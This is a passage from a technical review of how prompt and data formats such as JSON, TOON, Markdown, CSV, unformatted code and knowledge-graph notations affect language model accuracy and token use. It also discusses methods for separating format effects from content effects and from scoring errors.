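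The extra token use from this unfamiliarity grew with the size of the schema only for Haiku, the weaker model. Haiku used 1.14 times as many tokens with TOON as with YAML when the schema had 10 tables, and 2.12 times as many when it had 1,000. Claude Opus 4.5 used about 1.37 times as many at every size. Splitting the schema into files of about 250 tables kept the extra token use from growing, even with 10,000 tables in total. McMillan gave the models no advice on how to search TOON files, and a few examples in the prompt might have eliminated some of the extra tokens.

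*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found, however, that the instructions needed to teach a model TOON often cancel much of the token saving when the data is short. For example, if the instructions take 200 tokens and TOON uses 40% fewer tokens than JSON, TOON reduces the total only when the JSON version is longer than 500 tokens.

Failed calls also use up the savings. Suppose a compact format makes each call cheaper by a share s, and a share f of the calls fail and have to run again. The expected cost of a successful call, compared with a JSON call that always works, is

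cost = (1 − s) / (1 − f)

The compact format is cheaper only if its failure rate is lower than the fraction it saves per call, so a format that saves 15% is no longer cheaper once 15% of its calls fail. In an agent, the break-even failure rate is lower because each failed attempt also adds text to the conversation.

Kutschka and Geiger tested TOON on four sets of tool-using tasks with five configurations of open models, including Qwen3-32B with and without a reasoning step. When the models read TOON but still wrote their tool calls in JSON, they used 2–18% fewer tokens, and their accuracy fell by up to 9 points. When they also had to write TOON, Qwen3-32B used 8% more tokens than with JSON with reasoning and 11% more without it, because failed calls led to extra rounds.

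With a reasoning step, Qwen3-32B read TOON as accurately as JSON, but without one it was 8 points less accurate on TOON. The effect of the format also depended on the task. Switching to TOON lowered Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy from 89% to 53% on one kind of task and raised it by 13 points on another.

*ONTO* (2026) found that YAML used only 1–6% fewer tokens than JSON on 1,000 records, while a notation that stated each field name once used 46–51% fewer. A shorter version may also lose content. *K2-Horizon* (2026) found that describing tools in Markdown took 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON, but its early compact versions left out or distorted parts of the tool definitions.

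### Code without its layout

Source code contains many spaces and line breaks that help people read it but don't affect how it runs. In Java, `int sum = a + b;` and `int sum=a+b;` mean the same thing. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all optional spaces, indentation and line breaks from 1,317 programs in C++, C#, Java and Python. They then had ten models fill in a missing middle part of each program and used tests to check whether the completed program worked.

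Removing code formatting produced a statistically significant change in accuracy in only four of the 40 combinations of model and language. All four were gains, such as GPT-4o's rise from 66.4% to 71.5% in Python. The largest loss was 4.2 points, for the small model Phi-3.5 in C++. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 79.1% with formatting and 80.0% without.

Removing formatting from the code in the prompt cut its token count by 24.5% on average. The reduction was 34.9% for Java, 31.1% for C++ and 25.3% for C#, but only 6.5% for Python, because indentation and line breaks are part of Python's syntax. The models still wrote their own code with the usual formatting, so output tokens fell by only 2.5%.

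Removing only one kind of code formatting lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy more than removing all of it. Its accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower when only spaces, only indentation or only line breaks were missing. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because partly formatted code is rarer in training data.

Asking for unformatted output was riskier. A detailed instruction to omit formatting cut GPT-4o's output by 27.2% on average, but its accuracy in Python fell from 71.5% to 59.7%. Gemini 1.5 Flash deleted spaces that the language required, writing `staticbool` for `static bool`, and its accuracy in C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%. Models tolerate the loss of spaces that carry no information, but a program fails when a name or keyword changes, as happened with the damaged coding prompts of Romanou and colleagues.

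### Later comparisons of stronger and weaker models

In most tests from the second half of 2026, stronger models varied less between formats, but the reason is less clear. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, described one software design in five ways, from plain prose to formal code contracts, and had six models build it. A model scored each result from 1 to 10. The best and worst descriptions differed by 0.17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.92 for GPT-5, 0.83 for GPT-5-mini and 2.42 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

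Each of those averages covers only three runs. Sonnet's three runs with a single description ranged from 7.25 to 9.50, so a gap of about 2 points can occur without a change in format. Some descriptions also gave more detail than others, such as the exact data each request should contain, and the extra detail may have helped the weaker models more than the notation did.

A second experiment shows that missing content can look like a format effect limited to weaker models. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), Canedo gave six models facts from Wikidata, a public database, in seven notations. The average spread in F1 score across notations was 0.160 for the cheaper models and 0.062 for the stronger ones. The two worst notations gave each relation only as a code, such as P17 instead of "country". On the simplest questions, the spread was 0.234 over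 all seven notations but only 0.021 over the five that included the names. Stronger models may have learned more of Wikidata's codes in training. If so, they would lose that advantage with a company's private codes.

Moderate amounts of extra text also made little difference to scores in that experiment. The longest notation took 2,383 tokens for 50 facts and the shortest took 644, yet both were among the five that scored well. Raising the number of facts from 50 to 200 changed the score by only 0.007.

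Finished models' tolerance of different formats probably comes partly from the training they receive after learning to predict text. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested two base models, which have not had this later training, on tasks that require tools. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 4.3% of the tasks at the first attempt when the prompt used JSON and 33.0% when it combined Markdown with XML tags. MiMo-V2.5 solved 14.7% with JSON and 42.0% with the combination. Developers can also train for format tolerance deliberately. K2-Horizon's developers mixed nine combinations of tool formats into their models' training.

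A recent result suggests that how a prompt's requirements are stated still matters for very capable models. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of reasoning about users' preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 86.2% with the original requirements and 99.2% when they were given as explicit JSON. Claude 5 Sonnet rose from 86.9% to 93.4%. Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's gain came from tasks that depended on a preference, where its score rose from 65.6% to 98.9%. The explicit version may have resolved ambiguities in the original, in which case the gain came from clearer content rather than from JSON.

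### The same facts at 2,000 and 512,000 tokens

Eliav tested input length and format together, using a fictional world called the Book of Veyra. A program, not a language model, generated its 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, each with a unique name and a list of attributes. No model could have learned these facts in training, so a correct answer had to come from the prompt.

The program wrote the same facts in four forms: Markdown with headings and bullet points, the same lines as plain text, flowing prose, and small tables. Eliav then cut the collection into six lengths, from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, and asked five models for single facts, such as the name of a star. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash received all six lengths. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models received only the lengths up to 128,000 tokens.

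Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered 98–100% of the questions correctly in every format. The table shows the main differences beyond that length.

| Model and length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Tables | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 | 81.7% | 38.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 | 95.0% | 85.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 | 66.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% | 20.0 |
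| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 | 100.0% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 95.0% | 6.7 |

Plain text was Haiku's worst format by far. For Sonnet 5, it was the worst format at 256,000 tokens but the best at 512,000, the greatest length tested. A team that chose a format by testing Sonnet 5 at 256,000 tokens would have picked prose, which tied for last at 512,000.

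Each score rests on 20 questions that Eliav asked three times, so Gemini's 5-point spread amounts to three answers out of 60, possibly all to the same question. Haiku's spread amounts to 29 answers and is much harder to attribute to chance. The questions also changed with input length. When Eliav used the same questions at every length, Gemini's apparent improvement from 90% to 100% with Markdown disappeared.

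The lengths are approximate too, because the same facts take more tokens in some formats. Prose took 22% more tokens than plain text, Markdown 26% more and tables 37% more. At the greatest length, the plain version had about 374,000 tokens and the table version 512,000. Sonnet may therefore have done best with plain text partly because it was shorter, but length cannot explain why Haiku did worst with plain text.

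Long inputs mostly made the models decline to answer. Three in four of Sonnet's wrong answers with Markdown at 512,000 tokens were statements that it had insufficient information. When a question contained a false claim, such as a wrong diameter for a star, Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000. No model invented a fact in 5,760 answers to questions about things the text did not mention. Refusals are less dangerous than confident wrong answers because a pipeline can detect them more easily.

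### Up to 160 instructions at once

Eliav also gave the same five models 10 to 160 rules at once for a short essay, such as a required first word, a fixed number of paragraphs and words to avoid. A program checked every rule. With 10 rules, Sonnet 5 followed all of them in 93.8% of its essays, and the weakest model, Qwen 27B, did so in 58.8%. With 40 rules, the rates were 23.8% and 9.4%. With 80, no model got above 2% in any format.

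The share of essays that follow every rule is a strict measure. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it follows all 10 rules in 60% of its essays (0.95^10) and all 80 in 1.7% (0.95^80). A model can therefore score near zero while following nearly every rule. Scores that low also leave little room for formats to differ, so the share of individual rules followed is a better test of format.

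On that measure, Markdown and plain text mostly differed by about 2 points or less, and neither was consistently better. Qwen 35B scored 4.8 points higher with plain text at 160 rules. The clear exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 18.1 points lower with 40 rules in prose than in plain text. Its replies to the prose version often contained a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay.

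Whether the rules were in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, or in the user's message often mattered more than their format. With 160 rules, Haiku did 6.6 points better and Gemini 8.7 points worse when the rules were in the user's message.

### Strong models under heavy load

Eliav proposes that format matters more as a model approaches its own effective limit, regardless of token count. Several results fit this. Haiku answered almost perfectly in every format at 64,000 tokens, but its scores varied by 48 points between formats at 128,000. Its search costs with TOON also rose as the schema grew, while Opus's did not. Harder tasks may have the same effect as longer inputs, since *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on hard competition maths when it had to give structured answers.

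The idea is hard to use for prediction, though. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both accept a million tokens, but at 512,000 Sonnet's spread was three times as large as Gemini's. Because the effective limit can only be found by testing, a team's best evidence is a test of its own model with inputs as long as the longest it expects to process.

The strongest models have had the least testing on long inputs. In McMillan's comparison of four formats, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 worked with a schema of about 6,000 tokens. Eliav's longest inputs went to Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, neither of which is its maker's most capable model. Kutschka and Geiger left out GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because of the cost. None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so it is still unknown whether format matters for those models when the prompt contains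 hundreds of thousands of tokens.

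## How can the effect of format be separated from the effect of content?

A difference in score between two formats is a format effect only if both formats gave the model the same information. Several comparisons described so far do not meet that condition, or nobody checked whether they do. Markdown cannot mark merged cells, a generated description of a table can leave out an order number, and two of the seven notations that Canedo tested on Wikidata facts used codes where the other five used names.

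A fair comparison takes four steps:

1. Start from one set of records and have a program write it in each format, so that nobody rewords the facts along the way.
2. Ask the same model the same questions, with the same instructions and settings.
3. Score all the answers with one scorer, after checking that it can read the replies to every format.
4. Compare the answers question by question.

Ma and colleagues worked this way when they wrote the same tables row by row and column by column. The last step, comparing results question by question, gives more information than comparing two averages. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly with CSV and 154 with JSON, a gap of 3 percentage points. It might get 150 right with both formats, 10 only with CSV, 4 only with JSON, and 36 with neither. The gap then comes entirely from the 14 questions the model got right with only one format,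 and equals (10 − 4) / 200 = 3%. A person can read those 14 questions. If all ten that the model got wrong only with JSON ask about currency, the program that wrote the JSON probably dropped the currency column. The next section covers significance tests and repeated runs, which help judge whether a split of ten to four could be chance.

### The round-trip test

Each rendering needs a round-trip test, in which a program parses it back into records and compares them with the originals. If the Harlow order, written as a line of CSV, parses back into the same five fields with the same values, the rendering has preserved them. On a whole file, the test catches a missing column, a shortened amount, or a comma inside a customer's name that splits one field into two.

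Some formats can lose or change details of the data. CSV cannot record whether a value is text or a number, or whether a blank cell is intentionally empty or missing, as *JTON* (2026) points out. A program may therefore read the order number 00482 as 482. In YAML 1.1, an unquoted "yes" means the logical value "true", according to *Reading Between the Curly Braces* (2026), so a program would change a column of yes/no answers when reading it. A language model that reads the same YAML still receives the word "yes", so this failure matters more to the next program in the pipeline than to the model.

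Two formats can pass the test and still differ in how easy they are to use. *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, Simon's paper on human thinking, calls two representations informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other, and computationally equivalent if the same information can be extracted from each with about the same amount of work. In one of its examples, one line cuts a rectangle into two squares, another runs from corner to corner, and the question is whether the lines cross inside the rectangle. Anyone with a drawing can see that they do. Someone with the coordinates has to solve a pair of equations, and someone with only a verbal description and the axioms of geometry has to prove a theorem.

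Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, added that the work needed to use a representation depends on the user's skills. For example, physics students who have not learned to draw conclusions from diagrams find them largely useless. In these terms, a format effect is a difference in work between informationally equivalent texts, which would help explain why its size and direction vary from model to model. The round-trip test checks only whether texts are informationally equivalent.

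The test can also pass because the parser has information that the model lacks. Suppose a program replaces the column name "amount" with "F3" and keeps a list of what each code stands for. A parser with that list can restore the table perfectly, but a model that receives only the coded table cannot tell whether F3 is an amount or a discount. The parser should therefore use only the text in the prompt.

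### Choices that may change the content

Removing a table's column names removes content, but shortening them is harder to classify as a change in format or content. Most people can recover "amount" from "amt", but "AT" could stand for many things. *Columbo* (2025) cites tests from 2023 in which abbreviated column names lowered accuracy by 10.54% when models translated questions into SQL, and by 3.83% when they answered questions about tables.

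A better name can add content that the table never had. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) gives the example of a chemical database with a table called `molecule`, whose `label` column held a plus or minus sign for each compound. A model wrote a wrong query when asked about compounds that cause cancer, but wrote a correct one after the table was renamed `Chem_Molecules` and the column `carcinogenic_flag`. A program could undo this renaming without error, so it would pass a round-trip test on the data, but the new column name indicates what the signs mean, which `label` did not.

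Fitch and Kurtz (2026), in *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata*, measured how much such information helps. They built a system that lets researchers ask questions about an archive of brain scans. A model turns each question into a database query, guided by an ontology, which is a formal description of the things in the archive and how they relate. They automatically generated eight versions of one ontology and tested them on the same 21 questions.

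| Version of the ontology | Best score | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full, with readable names, labels and comments | 100% | 17,600 |
| Labels and comments removed | 81% | 7,600 |
| Three compact lists that keep the readable names | 62–71% | 1,700–1,900 |
| Bare list of relations | 48% | 4,100 |
| Two versions with generic identifiers in place of names | 5–19% | 3,800–5,700 |

These differences are mostly content effects, because the versions at the bottom of the table tell the model less about the archive. The exact figures are uncertain because one question is worth nearly 5 points and each score is the best of 96 combinations of model, instructions and settings. The best results for the two versions without names came from different models than the best result for the full ontology. The paper also gives two figures for the lowest version, 10% in one place and 5% in another.

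Codes for people, places and firms raise the same problem. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) tested texts in which software had replaced such names with placeholders. In a question about solar eclipses, the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with two numbered locations, and the model chose a wrong answer. A program with the key could have restored both names. In a question about the euro's exchange rate, the software replaced the amounts with a general marker for money, and the model reached the opposite of the right conclusion. If several amounts share one marker, a reader cannot tell from the text alone which was which.

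Whether a code removes content therefore depends on the question. If "Customer 1" replaces "Harlow Ltd" in both the order file and the question, the file still gives the amount of the order but no longer shows which customers are limited companies.

A unit can appear in the column name, in every cell or in a note under the table. Moving it between these places preserves the content as long as it reaches the model. Converting values to another unit may change the content through rounding. For example, 22 pounds is 9.979 kilograms, and if a pipeline rounds this to 10 and later converts it back, the result is 22.05 pounds. A round-trip test on converted values therefore needs a stated tolerance, and the questions the model is asked should not require more precision than that tolerance allows.

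Row order carries no information in most tables, but in a log without timestamps it is the only record of the order of events. To make row order only a matter of format, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, excluded questions that refer to a row's position, such as the first or last, and kept dates and ranks attached to their rows. They took 60 tables with planted faults from *RADAR* and asked three models to list the rows whose faults could affect the answer. GPT-5 Mini found all of these rows in 43.9% of cases when they were near the beginning of the table and in 60.6% when they were near the end. Qwen Plus and MiniMax-M2.5 each improved by nearly 12 percentage points. The cells, the question and the correct answer were the same in both conditions, so the difference is an effect of format.

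The second experiment changed the content. On 154 faulty tables, models that could run code scored 39.0 to 59.1 points higher when people had corrected the errors, or removed the rows that could not be corrected, than when the errors were only marked. Marking the errors made a small, uncertain difference compared with the original tables. The two experiments' gains are not directly comparable, because the first measured how often models found the faults and the second how often they answered questions correctly. Still, a tidier row order would clearly not have replaced the repairs.

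A format that uses more tokens can lose content when a pipeline limits input length. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, HTML tables took 2.6 times as many tokens as CSV. If a pipeline cuts its input at 8,000 tokens, a table that takes 6,000 tokens in CSV fits, but the HTML version takes 15,600 and loses nearly half its text. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and computer security. They found that 24 had, or probably had, a problem with input that was too long for the model, and only ten of those discussed it. About 49% of the program functions with security flaws that they examined were longer than 512 tokens, a common limit for models in that field, so a model might never receive the flaw it was supposed to find. The round-trip test should therefore use the text that reaches the model after any cut.

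### What else changes with the format

Even when two renderings contain the same records, other things may differ between the two conditions.

| Confound | How it arises | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | One format gives "country", another gives P17 | Use the same names in every format |
| Length | The same table takes more tokens in HTML than in CSV | Check whether the scores follow length |
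| Order | Some notations regroup the facts by subject | Fix the order, or test it separately |
| Truncation | The longest version loses its last rows | Count tokens and check that the last record arrived |
| Different questions | The test program skips some questions in some conditions | Score only the questions that all conditions share |
| Instructions | An unfamiliar notation comes with an explanation | Test the explanation separately |
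| Form of the reply | The model answers in a style that the scorer cannot read | Check a sample of replies from each condition by hand |

Researchers cannot make every notation equally long without changing it, but they can choose conditions in which length and content predict different results. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) describes such a test. The prompts summarised a situation with either a histogram or a set of moments (figures such as the average and the spread). Each summary had a compact and a standard form, and the researchers confirmed that both could be converted back into exactly the same numbers.

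The compact histogram was 971 characters long, closer to the standard moments (789) than to the standard histogram (1,429). If length determined how the agents responded, their responses to the compact histogram should have resembled those to the moments. Across all six pairs of prompts, the size of the difference in responses had a rank correlation of 0.41 with a difference in content and −0.09 with a difference in length, where 0 means no relation. Six pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. The researchers also could not tell what made the compact histogram distinctive, because its length and notation had changed together.

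Instructions often change with the format because a new notation needs explaining. If the TOON prompt includes worked examples and the JSON prompt does not, the difference in scores includes the effect of the examples.

The strictest precautions appear in *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a plan for testing how the form of a scientific theory affects the program that a model writes from it. One version puts the theory into connected sentences, and the other puts it under labels such as "HOLD FIXED" and "INTERVENE". Both contain the same phrases and differ in length by at most 3%. The researchers prepared two independent wordings of every theory and required the main effects to appear in all four combinations of wordings, so that an average could not hide a reversal. Labels, capitals, bullets and layout still change together, so the plan allows conclusions only about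 the two versions as wholes, not about which of these features caused a difference.

### Testing every combination

To find out which of two changes caused a difference, researchers can test every combination of them, which is called a factorial design. Suppose a company compares two ways of giving a model its product data. Prose with readable names scores 0.90, and JSON with codes in place of names scores 0.66. The company concludes that prose is 24 points better than JSON. It then tests the two combinations it had left out. (These figures are invented.)

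| | Readable names | Codes | Loss from codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| JSON | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Loss from JSON | 0.02 | 0.02 | |

The syntax accounts for 2 of the 24 points and the names for the other 22, so the company can keep its JSON and recover nearly all of the lost points by putting the names back.

The losses from JSON and from codes add up because codes lower the score by the same amount in prose and in JSON. The interaction is the difference between the losses from codes in the two notations, here 0.22 − 0.22 = 0. If JSON with codes had scored 0.50, codes would have lowered the score by 22 points in prose and 38 in JSON, and JSON would have lowered it by 2 points with names and 18 with codes. The effect of syntax would then have no single value, and the company would have to state whether it meant the effect with names or with codes.

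*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case with a large interaction. Its agent answers questions by writing SQL, but starts with only a glossary of business terms, without the names of the database's tables and columns. The researchers copied 30 databases, keeping all the data, and gave every table and column a meaningless name such as `c_06e4c`. They tested the agent with a lookup tool that returned the table and column behind each business term, and without the tool, when it had to guess. The table gives the share of 135 tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved, averaged over three runs.

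| Names in the database | With the lookup tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| Meaningless | 87.4% | 22.2% |

Meaningless names lowered the agent's success rate by 1 point when it could look them up and by 54.6 points when it could not. The model could evidently write SQL with meaningless names, but it failed when it didn't know what they stood for. Most of the remaining 22.2% success rate without the lookup also depended on leaked information, because some glossary entries contained sample queries with the new names. The agent failed all 72 attempts at the 24 tasks where the glossary listed none of the new names.

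In the same experiments, a small overall difference combined two large, opposite effects. The agent's usual tool turned a request in business terms into SQL, which was also the agent's only way to learn the real names. On a second set of 197 tasks, removing the tool lowered Gemini's success rate by 6.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The lookup tool, which gave the names but wrote no SQL, allowed the two effects to be measured separately. Having the names raised the success rate by 24.9 points, while using the SQL-writing tool instead of the lookup lowered it by 18.3.

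This split is valid only if the two tools gave the agent the same information, so Khoeurn and colleagues counted the columns whose names had appeared before the agent submitted its final query. The average was 13.6 with the SQL-writing tool and 13.7 with the lookup. But in 35 of 411 pairs of runs, the agent with the SQL-writing tool had received fewer of the columns it needed, and in those pairs it trailed by 46 points. The gap between the tools was 16.1 points over all 411 pairs and 13.3 without those 35. A check that two conditions carry the same information should therefore cover each question, not just the average.

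They also tested whether the prompts explained the result, since the SQL-writing tool's prompt was 1,320 words long and the lookup's was 559. With shorter prompts for both, the lookup's lead on the first set of tasks grew from 8.4 to 12.3 points.

A factorial design cannot separate the effects of format and content if the outcome measure responds to format. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) crossed two instructions, one to reply in JSON and one to keep facts, rules of thumb and emotions apart, and measured how similar a model's replies were. Both instructions seemed to make the replies more consistent. The researchers later reinterpreted the JSON result because replies with the same structure resemble each other whatever they mean, and the measure could not distinguish similar structure from similar meaning.

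### A case study with a knowledge graph

Canedo's tests on Wikidata facts, published in September 2026, ran into most of the confounds in the table above, and the paper reports them. Wikidata is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". Answering a question takes one triple or a chain of several. For each of 125 questions, Canedo prepared a set of up to 50 triples, containing those needed for the answer and other true facts about related things. Six models received each set in seven notations, which gave 5,250 answers.

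Over all the questions, the five notations with readable names had F1 scores between 0.580 and 0.589, while the two with codes, JSON-LD and RDF/XML, scored 0.503 and 0.495. The gap was largest on one-step questions, where scores across all the notations spread over 0.234 but the five with names scored nearly the same. The names probably caused the gap, but the experiment cannot confirm this because no syntax appeared both with and without them. To confirm it, Canedo would have had to run a 2×2 design like the invented one above, adding names to JSON-LD and RDF/XML and putting codes into prose and Cypher, one of the five notations with names.

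The spread between notations fell to 0.036 on three-step questions. This may not mean that syntax stops mattering once a question needs reasoning, because all the one- and two-step questions came from one public collection and all the longer ones came from another. Among other differences, 76 of 82 sets of triples in the first collection contained the full answer, compared with 16 of 43 in the second. Average scores were 0.710 in the first and 0.270 in the second. The notations may have scored alike on the longer questions partly because many of those questions could not be answered from the triples in any notation.

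Canedo compared prompts that contained only the chain with prompts of 25 and 50 triples. The test program skipped some questions at some sizes, so each size was tested on a different set of questions, which produced an apparent effect of size.

| Triples in the prompt | Questions scored | F1 on those questions | F1 on the 77 shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chain | 125 | 0.591 | 0.752 |
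| 25 | 77 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| 50 | 105 | 0.649 | 0.730 |

The questions scored with 25 triples were easier than the full set, needing 1.49 steps on average compared with 2.11, which makes removing everything except the chain look harmful in the third column. On the 77 questions that all three conditions shared, the order reversed, and the small remaining differences could be due to chance.

The scorer caused another problem. The models had to cite the triples they used as well as answer, and a program checked whether these citations matched the prompt. Cypher at first had the lowest citation score of the seven notations, 0.686. The models had copied Cypher's variable names and capitals in their citations, but the program recognised only the plain version of each fact. No other notation lost marks for being copied faithfully. After Canedo corrected the error, Cypher's score rose to 0.839.

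The other problem affected a comparison of two instructions. The strict one told the models to use only the provided facts and to begin with "Answer:", while the permissive one also let them use their own knowledge and set no format. When a reply lacked that opening, a fallback routine in the scorer looked for the answer. The strict instruction scored 0.045 lower than the permissive one with the routine on and 0.039 higher with it off. Both differences were statistically significant, and both came from the same replies. More data could not have settled which was right, because the instruction determined the form of the reply and the scorer treated the two forms differently. Canedo reports the comparison as unmeasurable.

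Canedo also withdrew an earlier finding that giving models facts from the graph made them worse at long questions. In that comparison, the models with facts had the strict instruction, while those without could answer from what they had learned in training. With the strict instruction in both conditions, the facts helped on questions of one to three steps, and the result for four-step questions was inconclusive.

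After these corrections, the content of the prompt mattered far more than its notation. In one experiment with four models, Canedo kept the chain and the total of 50 triples but replaced the other triples with facts from an unrelated question. F1 changed by 0.003. In another, all the triples, including the chain, were replaced with facts from an unrelated question. F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005 with the strict instruction and from 0.627 to 0.231 with the permissive one. Almost all of that remaining 0.231 came from questions that the models could answer without any facts. By comparison, the best and worst notations differed by 0.093 over the same 125 questions.

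The second experiment both removed the needed facts and added unrelated ones. Since unrelated facts did no measurable harm when the needed facts were present, most of the loss probably came from their absence. A few of Canedo's original sets also had unrelated facts in place of the needed ones, by accident. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the software had collected facts about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond, so changing the notation could not have supplied the answer.

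### When the two cannot be separated

Syntax is the easiest part of format to isolate. *Lost in Serialization* (2025) tested models on graphs written as lists of connections and changed only the syntax of the list, so differences in each model's scores can only come from the syntax or from chance. The small model Qwen-7B did best with JSON, at 34%. The much larger gpt-oss-120B scored about 88% with every syntax but one.

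Other choices change form and content at once. A table row that reads "Harlow Ltd, 1250.00" does not show whether the firm ordered, paid or owes that amount, but a sentence needs a verb, so the writer has to choose one. If the column names do not settle the question, the verb adds either information that the table lacked or a mistake. The same applies to graphs. Canedo points out that the often-cited experiments by Fatemi and colleagues, which found differences of 4.8 to 61.8% between ways of writing a graph, varied the names and the framing as well as the layout. One version described the connections as friendships. A model's training data includes a great deal about friendships, and some of that may help or mislead it.

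Improvements that combine several changes are hard to interpret. Fitch and Kurtz mention an earlier case in which GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.08 to 0.60 after researchers redesigned an ontology. The redesign renamed the entries, added logical rules and filtered the questions all at once, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the renaming.

Fitch and Kurtz's own comparison of two query languages has a similar limit. The best model answered all 21 questions when it wrote queries in SPARQL, a language for knowledge graphs, and 12 of 21 when it wrote SQL for a database that a program had generated from the same ontology. The names, data and questions were the same, but the conversion to tables dropped some explicit statements about relations, such as that "experiment of study" is the reverse of "study has experiment". The 43-percentage-point gap therefore combines the effects of the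 language and the lost statements. Fitch and Kurtz expect that a hand-designed database would narrow it.

In such cases, before testing, researchers can list the facts needed to answer the questions and check each version against that list. If the lower-scoring version lacks any of them, researchers can add the missing facts and rerun the test. For the SQL database, that would mean describing in the prompt how the tables connect in both directions. If the gap closes, the missing facts caused it. Any remaining gap is a better estimate of the format effect than the original 43 points, although it still includes the effect of any content differences that the list missed.

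## How much of a measured format effect is noise or scoring error?

Two formats that carry the same facts can get different scores even when the model uses those facts equally well. The scorer may misread replies to one of the formats, or the gap may be due to chance. More data reduces only the effect of chance, so it makes sense to check the scorer first.

### When the scorer creates the gap

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The templates differed in wording, option labels and how they asked for the answer.

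They scored most of the benchmarks in two ways. The usual automatic method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, without using a written reply. The other method used a second model as a judge, which received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the answer.

With probability scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC, the set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which is impossible with so small a deviation. A range of 1.7 would fit.) One template told the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". The natural next word is "I", so the probabilities of the answer letters at that point may not reflect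 the model's choice well.

Rankings of the four open models also became more stable. Average agreement between templates, where 1 means that every template ranks the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. On a maths test whose automatic scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, agreement was 0.96 with either method, so a careful scoring program can do as well as a judge.

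Probability scoring and a judge use different evidence, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of marking. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) isolates that effect by scoring one saved set of Qwen3-8B replies to 1,319 school maths problems in different ways. Accuracy was 90.4% when taking the last number in each reply, 87.9% when taking the number after an agreed marker, and 54.6% when searching for certain phrases or equals signs.

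An error like this distorts a comparison of formats only if it affects one format more than another, which happens when the prompt changes the style of the reply. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), the scoring program could not read 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's replies when the prompt included five examples. These failures lowered the model's F1 score by about 0.53, twice the real loss of about 0.27. A better scoring program reduced the unreadable share to 2%.

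Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found the same kind of fault in their own scoring code, which looked for the answer at the very start of the reply or of its last line. Five small models scored 70.5–89.7% on ARC with ordinary prompts and 9.8–19.8% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Changing only the scorer recovered most of the lost accuracy.

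Scoring errors can affect stronger models too. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest based on linguistics olympiad problems, lightly cleaning up the replies raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

### What remains with better scoring

Hua and colleagues also had three students mark 3,600 answers by hand. At least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of those from GPQA. Hua and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that templates matter little. This is fair for average accuracy, where changes in each direction nearly cancel, but the changes don't cancel for a pipeline that asks each question once.

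Their templates also left out most of the changes that did the most damage elsewhere, such as heavy typos and different table layouts. More lenient scoring could not have corrected most of the errors that small models made in Ma and colleagues' table tests, because most of the wrong answers were real values from the wrong cell.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found another large effect after dealing with the fault in their scorer. They moved the task instruction away from the single sentence to be classified. Accuracy fell by 6.1 to 47.1 points in all ten combinations of five small models and two tests. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same change moved accuracy by at most 6.3 points in either direction. Some of the loss may still come from the form of the replies. Mistral-7B scored 43.4% on a test with only two labels, which is worse than guessing and suggests some replies contained no valid label.

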